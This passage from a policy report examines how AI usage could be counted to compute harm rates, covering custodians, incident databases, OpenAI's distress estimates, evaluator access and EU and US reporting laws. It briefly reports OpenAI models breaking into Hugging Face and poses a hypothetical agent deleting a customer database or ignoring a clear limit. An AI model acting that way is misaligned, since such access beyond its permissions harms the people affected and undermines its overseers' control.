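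The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the information the companies most want to protect can be what evaluators need to judge a model's risks.

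A rule against working at two companies would hinder a shared usage count, because a custodian has to handle several companies' data at once. But the companies have reason to worry about leaks, because a custodian's employee might later join one of their rivals.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had acknowledged in September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

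In earlier work, companies kept control over what METR could publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole document or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but the reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic offered broader access.

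The new agreements with OpenAI give evaluators more freedom. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Before publishing anything it learned only from talking to an employee, Apollo needs either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give the full version to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and it can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

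Readers cannot tell a complete report from one with large omissions unless the report discloses them. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies could remove any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through, for any reason.

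## What would a count of AI use tell a safety monitor?

If two pharmacies each sell thirty 10 mg tablets of the same drug, their records match, so a safety researcher can add the sales together. But AI companies measure use in several units, and which product looks dangerous can depend on the unit.

### Which unit?

| Unit | Harms it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up in one person, such as dependence on a companion chatbot | Someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who chats all day |
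| Conversations | A bad response at a particular moment, such as dangerous medical advice | One conversation may be a single question, another a month of exchanges |
| Tokens | Errors that can occur anywhere in a text, such as invented facts | Some models produce long reasoning before a short answer |
| Completed tasks | Failures in delegated work, such as a wrong refund | The count omits tasks that an agent abandoned, perhaps after doing damage |
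| Agent hours | Harm from systems that act with nobody watching, such as deleted files | A faster agent does more in each hour |

Agent hours are the closest equivalent to the mileage of driverless cars. But if a new version works twice as fast and makes the same number of mistakes per task, its mistakes per hour double, even though its customers are no worse off.

Token counts are a poor guide to how much people rely on AI, though they are easy to collect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that reasoning models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for small improvements, and that Google's token figures include the AI built into every search. If tokens per answer grow tenfold while the number of bad answers stays the same, harm per token falls by 90 per cent even though nobody is safer.

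Two comparisons in that study give very different impressions of progress. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents involving generative AI in the news-based AI Incident Database roughly doubled, while businesses' spending on access to advanced models grew 25-fold. Incidents per dollar therefore fell by about 91 per cent. Between 2024 and 2025, a combined measure of OpenAI's content moderation grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation per message fell by only 12.5 per cent. The two comparisons cover different harms and periods, so the choice between dollars and messages doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the incidents-per-dollar figure might conclude that AI had become about eleven times safer in two years.

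Mengesha and colleagues choose a unit to fit a question rather than for convenience. The question has a fixed form: among certain subjects with an opportunity to come to harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? Their study of chatbots and suicide asked about conversations in which users brought up suicide. A regulator worried about dependence might instead ask how many teenagers with a companion chatbot come to rely on it each year, and would need to know how many teenagers have one. Companies should report several units because different harms need different ones.

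### Two models and two rankings

Suppose a regulator compares two models, A and B, using a year of harm reports. These figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm reports | 40 | 25 | – |
| Conversations | 2 billion | 200 million | – |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.125 | 6.25 |
| Tasks per conversation | 1 | 10 | – |
| Reports per million tasks | 0.02 | 0.0125 | 0.625 |

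Model A has more reports than model B (40 against 25), but B has 6.25 times as many per conversation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 3.8 to 10.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Differences in reporting could explain much of this ratio. B's users might be programmers who know how to file a complaint, or B's maker might put a "report a problem" button on every screen. If harm from B is three times as likely to be reported to the regulator, correcting for that lowers the ratio to about 2, which drug-safety researchers would find hard to interpret. Cerivastatin's ratio of 36 would still be about 12 after the same correction.

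The number of tasks matters even more. If people ask A one question at a time but give B ten jobs per session, both models complete 2 billion tasks a year. B's rate per task is then 0.625 times A's, which reverses the ranking. If we also correct for reporting, B's rate is about a fifth of A's.

Both rankings are correct. An office manager with ten invoices to process should care about errors per task and would choose B. A regulator who wants to know how often conversations end badly should look at the rate per conversation, where B is worse. A ratio of 6.25 is a good reason to read B's 25 reports and look into how people use B, but it is too weak to justify a public warning that B is the more dangerous model.

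### What counts as a harm?

The regulator would also need reliable harm reports. Public incident databases are the obvious source, but their entries describe different kinds of things.

When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave bad responses, and three broader accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Counting entries therefore gives a sixfold rise, while counting conversations gives a rise of at least five-thousandfold.

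News coverage also affects which companies appear in incident databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that these databases over-represent large English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, which owns Google. That may reflect how many people use ChatGPT, how closely journalists watch OpenAI or how often its products fail.

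Slow harms are especially easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that the records overrepresent sudden, alarming events. A child who gradually comes to depend on a chatbot may never experience a single event that a reporter could write about. Every account came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none came directly from a child.

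Companies that are open about their failures can look worse than secretive ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes become more visible in its records, and that people seldom report safety controls that worked.

AI companies publish their own figures, but these often measure enforcement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* drew on legal notices OpenAI received in the European Union, accounts Anthropic banned, and both companies' reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. A company that spends more on detection will find more violations, and the totals mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented. When OpenAI withdrew its "discoverable links" feature in 2024, it removed users' links in bulk. These removals made up over 80 per cent of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year, so the study excluded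 them.

Reporting laws will not fill the gap soon. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's definition of a "serious incident" excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The California and New York laws apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. If a chatbot gave thousands of people bad medical advice but none was seriously injured, its maker would probably not have to report the bad advice under any of these laws.

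Dividing incidents by a shared count of AI use would give a useful rate only if incident reports followed a few common rules. Each report should state whether anyone was harmed, how many people the failure affected and how it was discovered. Safety tests and deaths would then be counted separately.

### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI can see both how much people use ChatGPT and what goes wrong in their conversations. In October 2025, it published estimates of how many users showed signs of mental distress. The last column below is calculated from the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced, according to the news site MyJoyOnline.

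| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers of people would count some users more than once. Suicidal intent and emotional attachment are equally common among users, but messages about suicide are more common than messages showing attachment. The definitions may explain part of that difference. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

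These estimates measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some of these people would have been just as distressed without it, and some may have found it helpful. A safety monitor would also want to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that it had cut undesired responses in suicide and self-harm conversations by 65 per cent, but it did not say how common they had been. The claim would fit a fall from 20 per cent of conversations to 7 per cent, or from 2 per cent to 0.7 per cent.

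OpenAI did publish absolute scores from a test, in which its new model behaved as desired 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. But the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The clinicians OpenAI asked to judge responses also agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Rare problems are hard to count even with every conversation available. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and OpenAI's software detects 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. The company would report 1.13 per cent instead of the true 0.15 per cent, and only about one in eight of the people flagged would be planning suicide. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of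 the real cases.

A company also has to decide to look for a particular harm. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Human review also has limits, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

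OpenAI has not published these estimates regularly. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and described new ways to test the model, but gave no new figures for the share of users in distress. The company had warned the previous October that future measurements might not be comparable with its first ones.

Outsiders have made progress in studying how models respond. In August 2026, Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic had given Transluce anonymised information on how real users seek mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic.

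Tests like these could be combined with a usage count. If a model mishandles 2 per cent of simulated role-play conversations about suicide, and the count shows a million such conversations a month, a first estimate would be 20,000 mishandled conversations a month. The estimate would be only as good as the simulations' resemblance to real conversations, but it would not depend on journalists or user complaints.

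### A minimum record

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask AI companies for data such as the number of users and requests, the sector, region and intended use, and the tools a system can operate. For safety monitoring, a shorter weekly record might be enough to start with. Each line would contain counts for a group of conversations or tasks, but none of their text.

| Field | Invented example | Why a monitor needs it |
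|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model B, version 3.2 | A fault may appear in one version only |
| Product | Consumer chat app | The same model can behave differently in another product |
| Broad purpose | Health advice | Harms vary with what people ask for |
| Region | Western Europe | Incident reporting and laws differ |
| Degree of autonomy | Answers questions only | An agent acting alone can do damage that a chatbot cannot |
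| Period | Week ending 27 November 2026 | Sudden changes may need a quick response |
| Amount of use | 3 million conversations, 1.8 million users | This is the denominator, in more than one unit |

The product field is easy to overlook. Most outside evaluators test models through the API, while most consumers use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study how the apps differ from the API.

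A usage count needs only a few levels of autonomy: the system answers questions, proposes actions for a person to approve, acts with occasional checks, or acts unattended. Incident reports must use the same levels for anyone to calculate an incident rate for unattended agents, which is not currently possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* lists the agent's access to tools as "unknown" in all 487 of its records.

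More detail would make the record more useful but less private. Dividing it by ten versions, four products, fifteen purposes, fifty regions and four levels of autonomy would give 120,000 possible lines a week, many covering so few people that the custodian would have to hide them. Using ten regions instead of fifty would reduce the total to 24,000. The record also leaves out age because companies often do not know it for certain, although it matters for harms to children. Chakarian (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that in October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use.

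### Who would classify purpose?

A company knows which model version and product a conversation used, but it has to infer the conversation's purpose unless that purpose is built into an app. The developer of a tool for screening job applications, for example, can declare its purpose. For general chatbots, someone must sort the conversations by purpose.

The custodian could supply one classifier, a program that assigns each conversation to a category, along with written definitions and examples. Every company would run it on its own computers and send back only the totals. This would avoid the current problem of three companies sorting conversations with three different models. When the custodian updated the classifier, companies would run the old and new versions on the same weeks of conversations, so that nobody mistook a change in the software for a change in behaviour.

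When Anthropic first checked the tool used in its pilot, about 3 per cent of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Anthropic also estimates that about 10 per cent of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, although the tool puts each conversation in a single group. A shared classifier could count a conversation under two purposes, as long as the overall total counted it once.

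To measure the classifier's errors, people would label a sample of conversations and compare their labels with the classifier's. The sample could be conversations donated by volunteers, or artificial ones that an auditor mixed into each company's traffic. Two people should label each conversation independently, because the classifier cannot be expected to agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other.

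An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total. She subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported share, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the suicide example above, this corrects the reported 1.13 per cent to 0.15 per cent. But if she thinks the false-alarm rate is 0.9 per cent when it is 1 per cent, she gets 0.26 per cent, which is 75 per cent too high.

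The same mistake barely changes the figure for a common purpose. If coding accounts for 35 per cent of conversations, the corrected figure would be 35.1 per cent. A routine count could therefore measure broad purposes well, but rare signs of distress would need special studies with trained reviewers.

### Use that would stay uncounted

The custodian would never receive data on some use, including private use of open-weight models. If people report harm from such a model but nobody counts most of its use, its calculated rate of reports per use will be too high.

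Substitutes for a direct count of use can be poor, as research on deepfakes (fake images and recordings of real people) shows. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025. To estimate use, they counted the stars, a kind of bookmark, that people had given eight major open-source tools on the software site GitHub, and halved a star's weight after 24 months. Stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool but don't measure how many fake videos people make with it. The researchers treat the result as a sign of how available the tools are, not how risky each use is.

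A count of customers' traffic would also omit AI companies' use of their own models. A developer may have agents write code and run experiments using a model it hasn't yet released. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites legal research concluding that the EU's AI Act applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out how to apply the Act's duties to a model in operation. A company could easily add its internal agent hours to the minimum record, listed as a separate product.

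The count would cover business use only partly. If a bank's contract bars an AI company from examining its requests, the custodian would receive only the volume, with the purpose marked "unknown". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the bank may also keep quiet about failures in order to protect its reputation. A low rate of reported failures in business use might then mean only that few businesses report them.

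Data on computing power could help estimate the size of these gaps, much as IQVIA uses stock purchases to estimate sales at pharmacies that do not report. Suppose reporting companies serve a billion conversations a week with 2 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), or 500 conversations per chip-hour. A company that rents 200,000 chip-hours a week but reports nothing would then be estimated to serve 100 million conversations a week.

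This works much less well than it does for drugs, because a box of tablets contains one product, while the same chip can be used to answer questions or train a new model. If the silent company spent half its chip-hours on training, and its agents used 20 times as much computing power per session, the true figure would be 2.5 million. The ratio would also change over time because, as Ansari explains, developers can get better results by having a model reason for longer or try a problem several times.

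Figures on computing power would miss small models that people run on their own laptops. They would be most useful for catching large discrepancies. If a company reported falling use while the computing power it rented to run its models doubled, the custodian should ask the company to explain the difference.

### Questions for a count, and questions for an investigator

A count would be most useful for measuring exposure. If researchers found that one version of a model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, the custodian could look up how many people had used that version for health questions in the past week. A regulator would respond very differently if the number were 5,000 rather than 50 million.

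Counts can also show how widely a risk has spread. Stein and colleagues give the example of many employers using the same few AI systems to screen job applications. A bias in one system could then shut the same applicants out of jobs at dozens of companies, even if no single employer saw anything unusual.

Weekly data would also be good for spotting sudden shifts. If unattended use of an agent tripled in a month, a regulator could ask about the agent's safeguards before reports of harm arrived. The rise might instead come from a new classifier or a company that had just started reporting, so the custodian would need to note such changes beside the figures.

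With decent incident data, a safety monitor can use a count of users to spot a rising rate of harm even when total harms are falling. Suppose a companion app drops from 10 million users to 4 million, and reported harms drop from 100 to 80. The rate of reported harm has doubled from 10 to 20 per million users. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "concentrating" and recommend protecting the people who remain exposed and finding out why they are faring worse.

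A count of AI use is a poor way to detect rare, deliberate misuse. One person seeking help with a weapon would not noticeably change a total of 2 billion conversations, and might split the request among several accounts or companies. The custodian would probably classify the pieces under broad categories like chemistry or homework. To find that person, a company needs its own detection systems and investigators who can examine the account.

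An investigator also needs records to explain what one agent did. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. The customer's instructions may have been ambiguous, the agent's permissions may have been too broad, or the agent may have ignored a clear limit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, details of the system and information about its tools among the evidence needed in such cases, and public databases contain none of these. Once the investigator had found the cause, the usage count would show how many other customers were running the same version unattended and how quickly someone should warn them.

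## What would make AI companies hand over usage data?

A pharmacy risks little when it sells its records. It already has them for billing, and the main buyers are drug makers, which do not compete with it. If the records help show that a drug damages muscles, the drug's maker loses sales and the pharmacy dispenses a different drug.

An AI company would supply data about its own product to a body that serves regulators and perhaps its rivals. That data could later support a public warning, a fine or a lawsuit against the company.

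Some companies would still gain from a shared count. OpenAI, for example, could use one to show how far its many entries in incident databases reflect ChatGPT's popularity. But each company would prefer the unit that makes its product look safest. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, model A's maker would prefer to publish its number of conversations, and model B's maker its number of tasks. If companies choose their own units, their figures will be hard to compare even if they all publish.

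### Payment, benchmarks, reputation and insurance

Money is unlikely to persuade the largest AI companies. The FDA's two prescription-data contracts of 2014 together cost about $7 million a year, which would mean little to a company with billions in revenue that is worried about lawsuits. No AI company seems to have sold its usage records for safety monitoring. Payment might work better with routing services and app developers that use several companies' models, since they lose little if one of those models turns out to be unsafe. OpenRouter, a routing service, has already taken part in a study of its own traffic.

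A custodian could instead offer benchmarks. A company that reported its use and incidents would learn how its incident rate compares with the average. American airlines similarly share flight data through ASIAS, a programme the Federal Aviation Administration launched in 2007, and can compare their safety records with the industry's. No such exchange exists for AI usage data. With only three or four large companies, an average could reveal a competitor's figures, so benchmarks suit the much larger number of companies that build apps on other firms' models.

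There is more evidence about reputation, but it is mixed. Anthropic opened its data to three research groups, and OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress, though no law required either to do so. But Anthropic controlled the sample, and OpenAI's update four months later gave no new estimates. AI companies averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores them on what they disclose. Changes to the criteria explain some of the fall, but the researchers found that companies were especially secretive about how people use their models and with what effects.

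On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, and an internal team and an independent outsider should check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would receive the reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties and does not provide for sharing usage figures.

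Insurers have a direct interest in such figures. A car insurer asks how far a customer drives, and an insurer of AI agents would want to know how many tasks the agents complete and how often a person checks their work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* had to build its own usage index, which suggests that insurers cannot yet get good data from AI companies. Insurers can also decline the risk. Since January 2026, standard policy wording for American businesses has included optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An insurer that got the data would probably keep it private so it could set better prices than its competitors.

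Large customers often want AI companies to keep less data, and OpenAI is building a monitoring system for customers who do not let it retain their conversations. A government could instead buy AI services only from companies that report how their services are used. The FDA similarly sought access to IMS Health's methods when it bought prescription data.

Voluntary sharing is therefore likely to produce occasional studies from willing companies. Stein and colleagues warn that such sharing depends on goodwill, so the companies on the best terms with a government may provide the most information. A safety monitor would also want data from the other companies.

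### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires monitoring after release but leaves most of the data with the company. Article 72, in the European Union's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still complies with the Act. Providers must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. They do not have to send anyone regular figures on use, but Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

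These duties have little effect so far. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the monitoring and incident duties as applying to some of those products since August 2026, but companies can do little to monitor their compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

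The amendment also made a common format less likely. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of mandatory elements, by February 2026. The Commission now has until September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template. A binding template could have made every provider record use in the same units.

The Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over chatbots such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. It can request information, inspect premises and order a company to keep data. If a company ignores a binding request, the Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

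According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), enforcement now covers the Act's ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. If the Office suspected a companion app of doing this, it could ask how many people used the app and for how long. It can use the answers only for the purposes of the Act, so it probably could not pass them to a custodian for general research.

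The Office can also question the makers of general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked additional questions of companies whose models pose systemic risks. Model makers face fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A regulator could use these powers to get an answer to a particular question, but a weekly count would need a standing duty to report.

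The European Commission's (2025) code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to such a duty. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signatories to the code promise to monitor their models after release. The code lists 11 example methods, from user feedback to bug bounties, including logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy. A company must take the list into account but need not use every method.

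Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, and keep the report up to date. It must describe the model's past and expected uses, including any use in developing or evaluating other models. The relevant measure does not specify a unit or format for this description, so one company could supply a table of conversations by purpose while another wrote that people mainly use its model for programming and office work.

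The code is more specific about testing. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code has no similar requirement for usage records. It does set specific deadlines for reporting incidents, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.

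A reporting duty does not guarantee that regulators hear of an incident first. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, says that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office gained its power to fine model makers the following month.

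### Can researchers use the Digital Services Act?

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, gives outsiders a right to data. Researchers who want to study systemic risks can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and their plans for protecting the data. If the regulator approves them, the company must provide access, though it can ask for changes to the request if it does not have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

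This right covers only services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has formally designated. A private conversation with a chatbot also falls outside the law's definition of an online platform, which is a service that spreads its users' content to the public. A chatbot that searches the web may still count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025. Designating that feature would give researchers a way to get data about searches, but perhaps not about a conversation in which someone asks for emotional support.

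The law can also apply to a chatbot inside a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how the social network X had deployed its chatbot, Grok. But even on these platforms, researchers have to apply separately for each project. They could check a usage count or study one harm in depth, but could not easily produce a regular count themselves.

### What American law requires

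California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. When they release a model, they must publish its intended uses, but they do not have to report how people use it.

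New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require usage data either. A federal law could also override both state laws. Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily do this to certain state AI laws.

The federal government's framework covers AI models only before their public release. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not ask for usage data or incident reports.

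Some officials had described the planned scheme as an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, a news and opinion site. The final order rules out mandatory licensing. It also includes no equivalent of the FDA's work after approval, such as collecting reports of side effects and buying prescription counts.

| Rule or agreement | Usage data | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider collects performance data but sends no regular figures | Yes, though the main high-risk rules start in 2027 and 2028 |
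| EU code of practice | A description of use, with no set unit | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | On request, for approved researchers and designated services | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, from 2027 |
| US framework of June 2026 | No | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | No |

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on a narrower American proposal. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted AI companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

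### The 2024 proposal

Stein and colleagues (2024) propose that companies give governments a much broader range of information, with each company reporting the data it is best placed to supply. The company that hosts a model would report how much each industry and region uses it, while the developer of an app would report what people use the app for. The table lists the main items and the drawbacks that Stein and colleagues see in each.

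| Information | Supplier | Why a government might want it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | Model hosts | To see how fast use is growing | Too coarse for many questions |
| Use by industry and region | Model hosts | To find critical services that rely heavily on AI | May show rivals where to find customers |
| Time out of service | Model hosts | To limit harm from outages | Competition may already keep outages short |
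| Purpose of requests and use of tools | App developers | To decide which uses need attention | May reveal business plans or proprietary tools |
| Chat logs, with users' consent | App developers | To study flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy; volunteers may be untypical |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | AI companies | To measure misuse | Companies may look less hard for misuse |

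The aim is to link these figures to reports of harm, and then to a response such as a new safeguard. A government would start by requesting a few items, then adjust its requests based on how useful they were.

The proposal allows for both voluntary and compulsory data sharing, with British examples of each. Payment companies give the UK's Office for National Statistics regular aggregated data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the office require businesses to answer its surveys. A statistical office seems a better model for counting AI use than a safety investigation, because a business that answers a survey is not under suspicion.

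*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more modest requirement that developers register each advanced model with the government before release and check the entry twice a year. The entry would summarise how the developer monitors the model after release, so the government would learn that a company analyses its conversations but not what the analysis found.

Their method of enforcement could be useful for a count, however. Besides fining developers that fail to register, they would require anyone using an advanced model to check that it was registered. If a similar rule covered usage reports, a developer that refused to supply them would lose its business customers. That would be a heavy penalty for filing a report late, so a government would probably want to start with fines.

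### Secrets, contracts, cost and surveillance

Usage figures can be valuable trade secrets. If published figures showed that law firms' use of one model had tripled in a few months, competitors would learn which product to build next. A regulator could keep each company's figures confidential and publish only old or combined ones, which would also reduce the antitrust risk. But Stein and colleagues point to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. A fairer rule would end the secrecy after a year or two and let the regulator release a figure sooner if it needed to warn the public.

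AI companies also owe confidentiality to their customers. A hospital's contract may bar its AI supplier from examining or sharing its requests. A legal duty to hand over usage data could be easier for the supplier than a voluntary scheme, because confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. The hospital would still need protection if it were the only one in its region using the model, because the region's "health care" figures would then describe that hospital alone. The custodian could combine them with the figures for neighbouring regions.

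The cost of reporting usage data depends on what the law requires. Companies already count requests for billing, but sorting conversations by purpose takes computing power and staff. They could sort a random sample rather than every conversation. With a sample of 250,000, the estimate for a purpose that accounts for 1 per cent of all conversations would fall between about 0.96 and 1.04 per cent 95 times out of 100. If classifying a conversation cost one cent, a weekly sample of that size would cost $130,000 a year. Checking the classifier and reviewing the output for privacy would add to this, but a large AI company could afford it. A start-up might not be able to, so a law could exempt companies below a certain number of users.

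Government surveillance is a more serious worry, especially if a law covers conversations as well as usage counts. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and political views. A government that received their conversations for safety research might later want them for policing or immigration enforcement. Removing names would not protect people enough, because they often identify themselves in what they write.

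American courts have limited bulk demands for customer data. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over monthly records on every host in the city, finding that it probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Weekly usage totals are much less intrusive than records about named people. The simplest safeguard is for the government never to receive the conversations, so it can't misuse them if its priorities change. A later law could still demand more data through the reporting system already in place.

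### Does free speech protect a company from having to report?

A reporting law in the United States would also face a First Amendment challenge. It would force companies to share data, whereas the Vermont law in Sorrell stopped sellers from sharing prescription data with marketers. Courts have separate tests for compelled speech.

The test that most favours the government comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising. The test allows a state to require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this test extends beyond advertising.

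Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states show how a law on AI usage data might fail. In one, the court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought the law probably forced companies to express views on contested subjects. In the other, it objected to a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children and give the state the assessments on request. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, so confidentiality alone may not be enough for a reporting law to survive a challenge.

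A count of users or conversations involves no such opinion, and in most cases neither does a label such as "programming" or "health advice". A law that made companies count their chatbots' "manipulative" replies would be much easier to challenge. A company might object to repeating the government's judgement of its product, even if it only ran the custodian's classifier. A safer law would require neutral totals and leave independent researchers to judge which replies were harmful.

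## Who should hold AI usage data, and under what rules?

If a law required AI companies to report neutral totals, someone would have to receive them, check them and decide who could see them. The companies could do this themselves. They could also pass the data to a commercial firm, a public body or a non-profit, or keep the data and answer questions sent by a central office. Each arrangement has a working example, most of them in medicine.

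### Leaving the data with the companies

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the company ran outsiders' questions on stored conversations, could withhold answers and paid for the runs. It kept the conversations on its own servers, so the pilot created no second copy that could be stolen, though a breach of those servers would expose everything people had typed. A company that holds the conversations can also answer detailed questions that can't be answered from a weekly total, such as how often users object when a chatbot refuses a request.

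This arrangement works badly when the company itself is under suspicion. The public learned of Bayer's own alarming figures on cerivastatin only through a lawsuit.

Ansari considers how well various methods of monitoring AI would work against different kinds of cheating, including a company lying about which model it is running. For that case, Ansari recommends that a regulator run the reporting system, as the FDA does for drug side effects. Ansari rates voluntary self-regulation as the weakest of four approaches, partly because an industry body can't bind companies that refuse to join.

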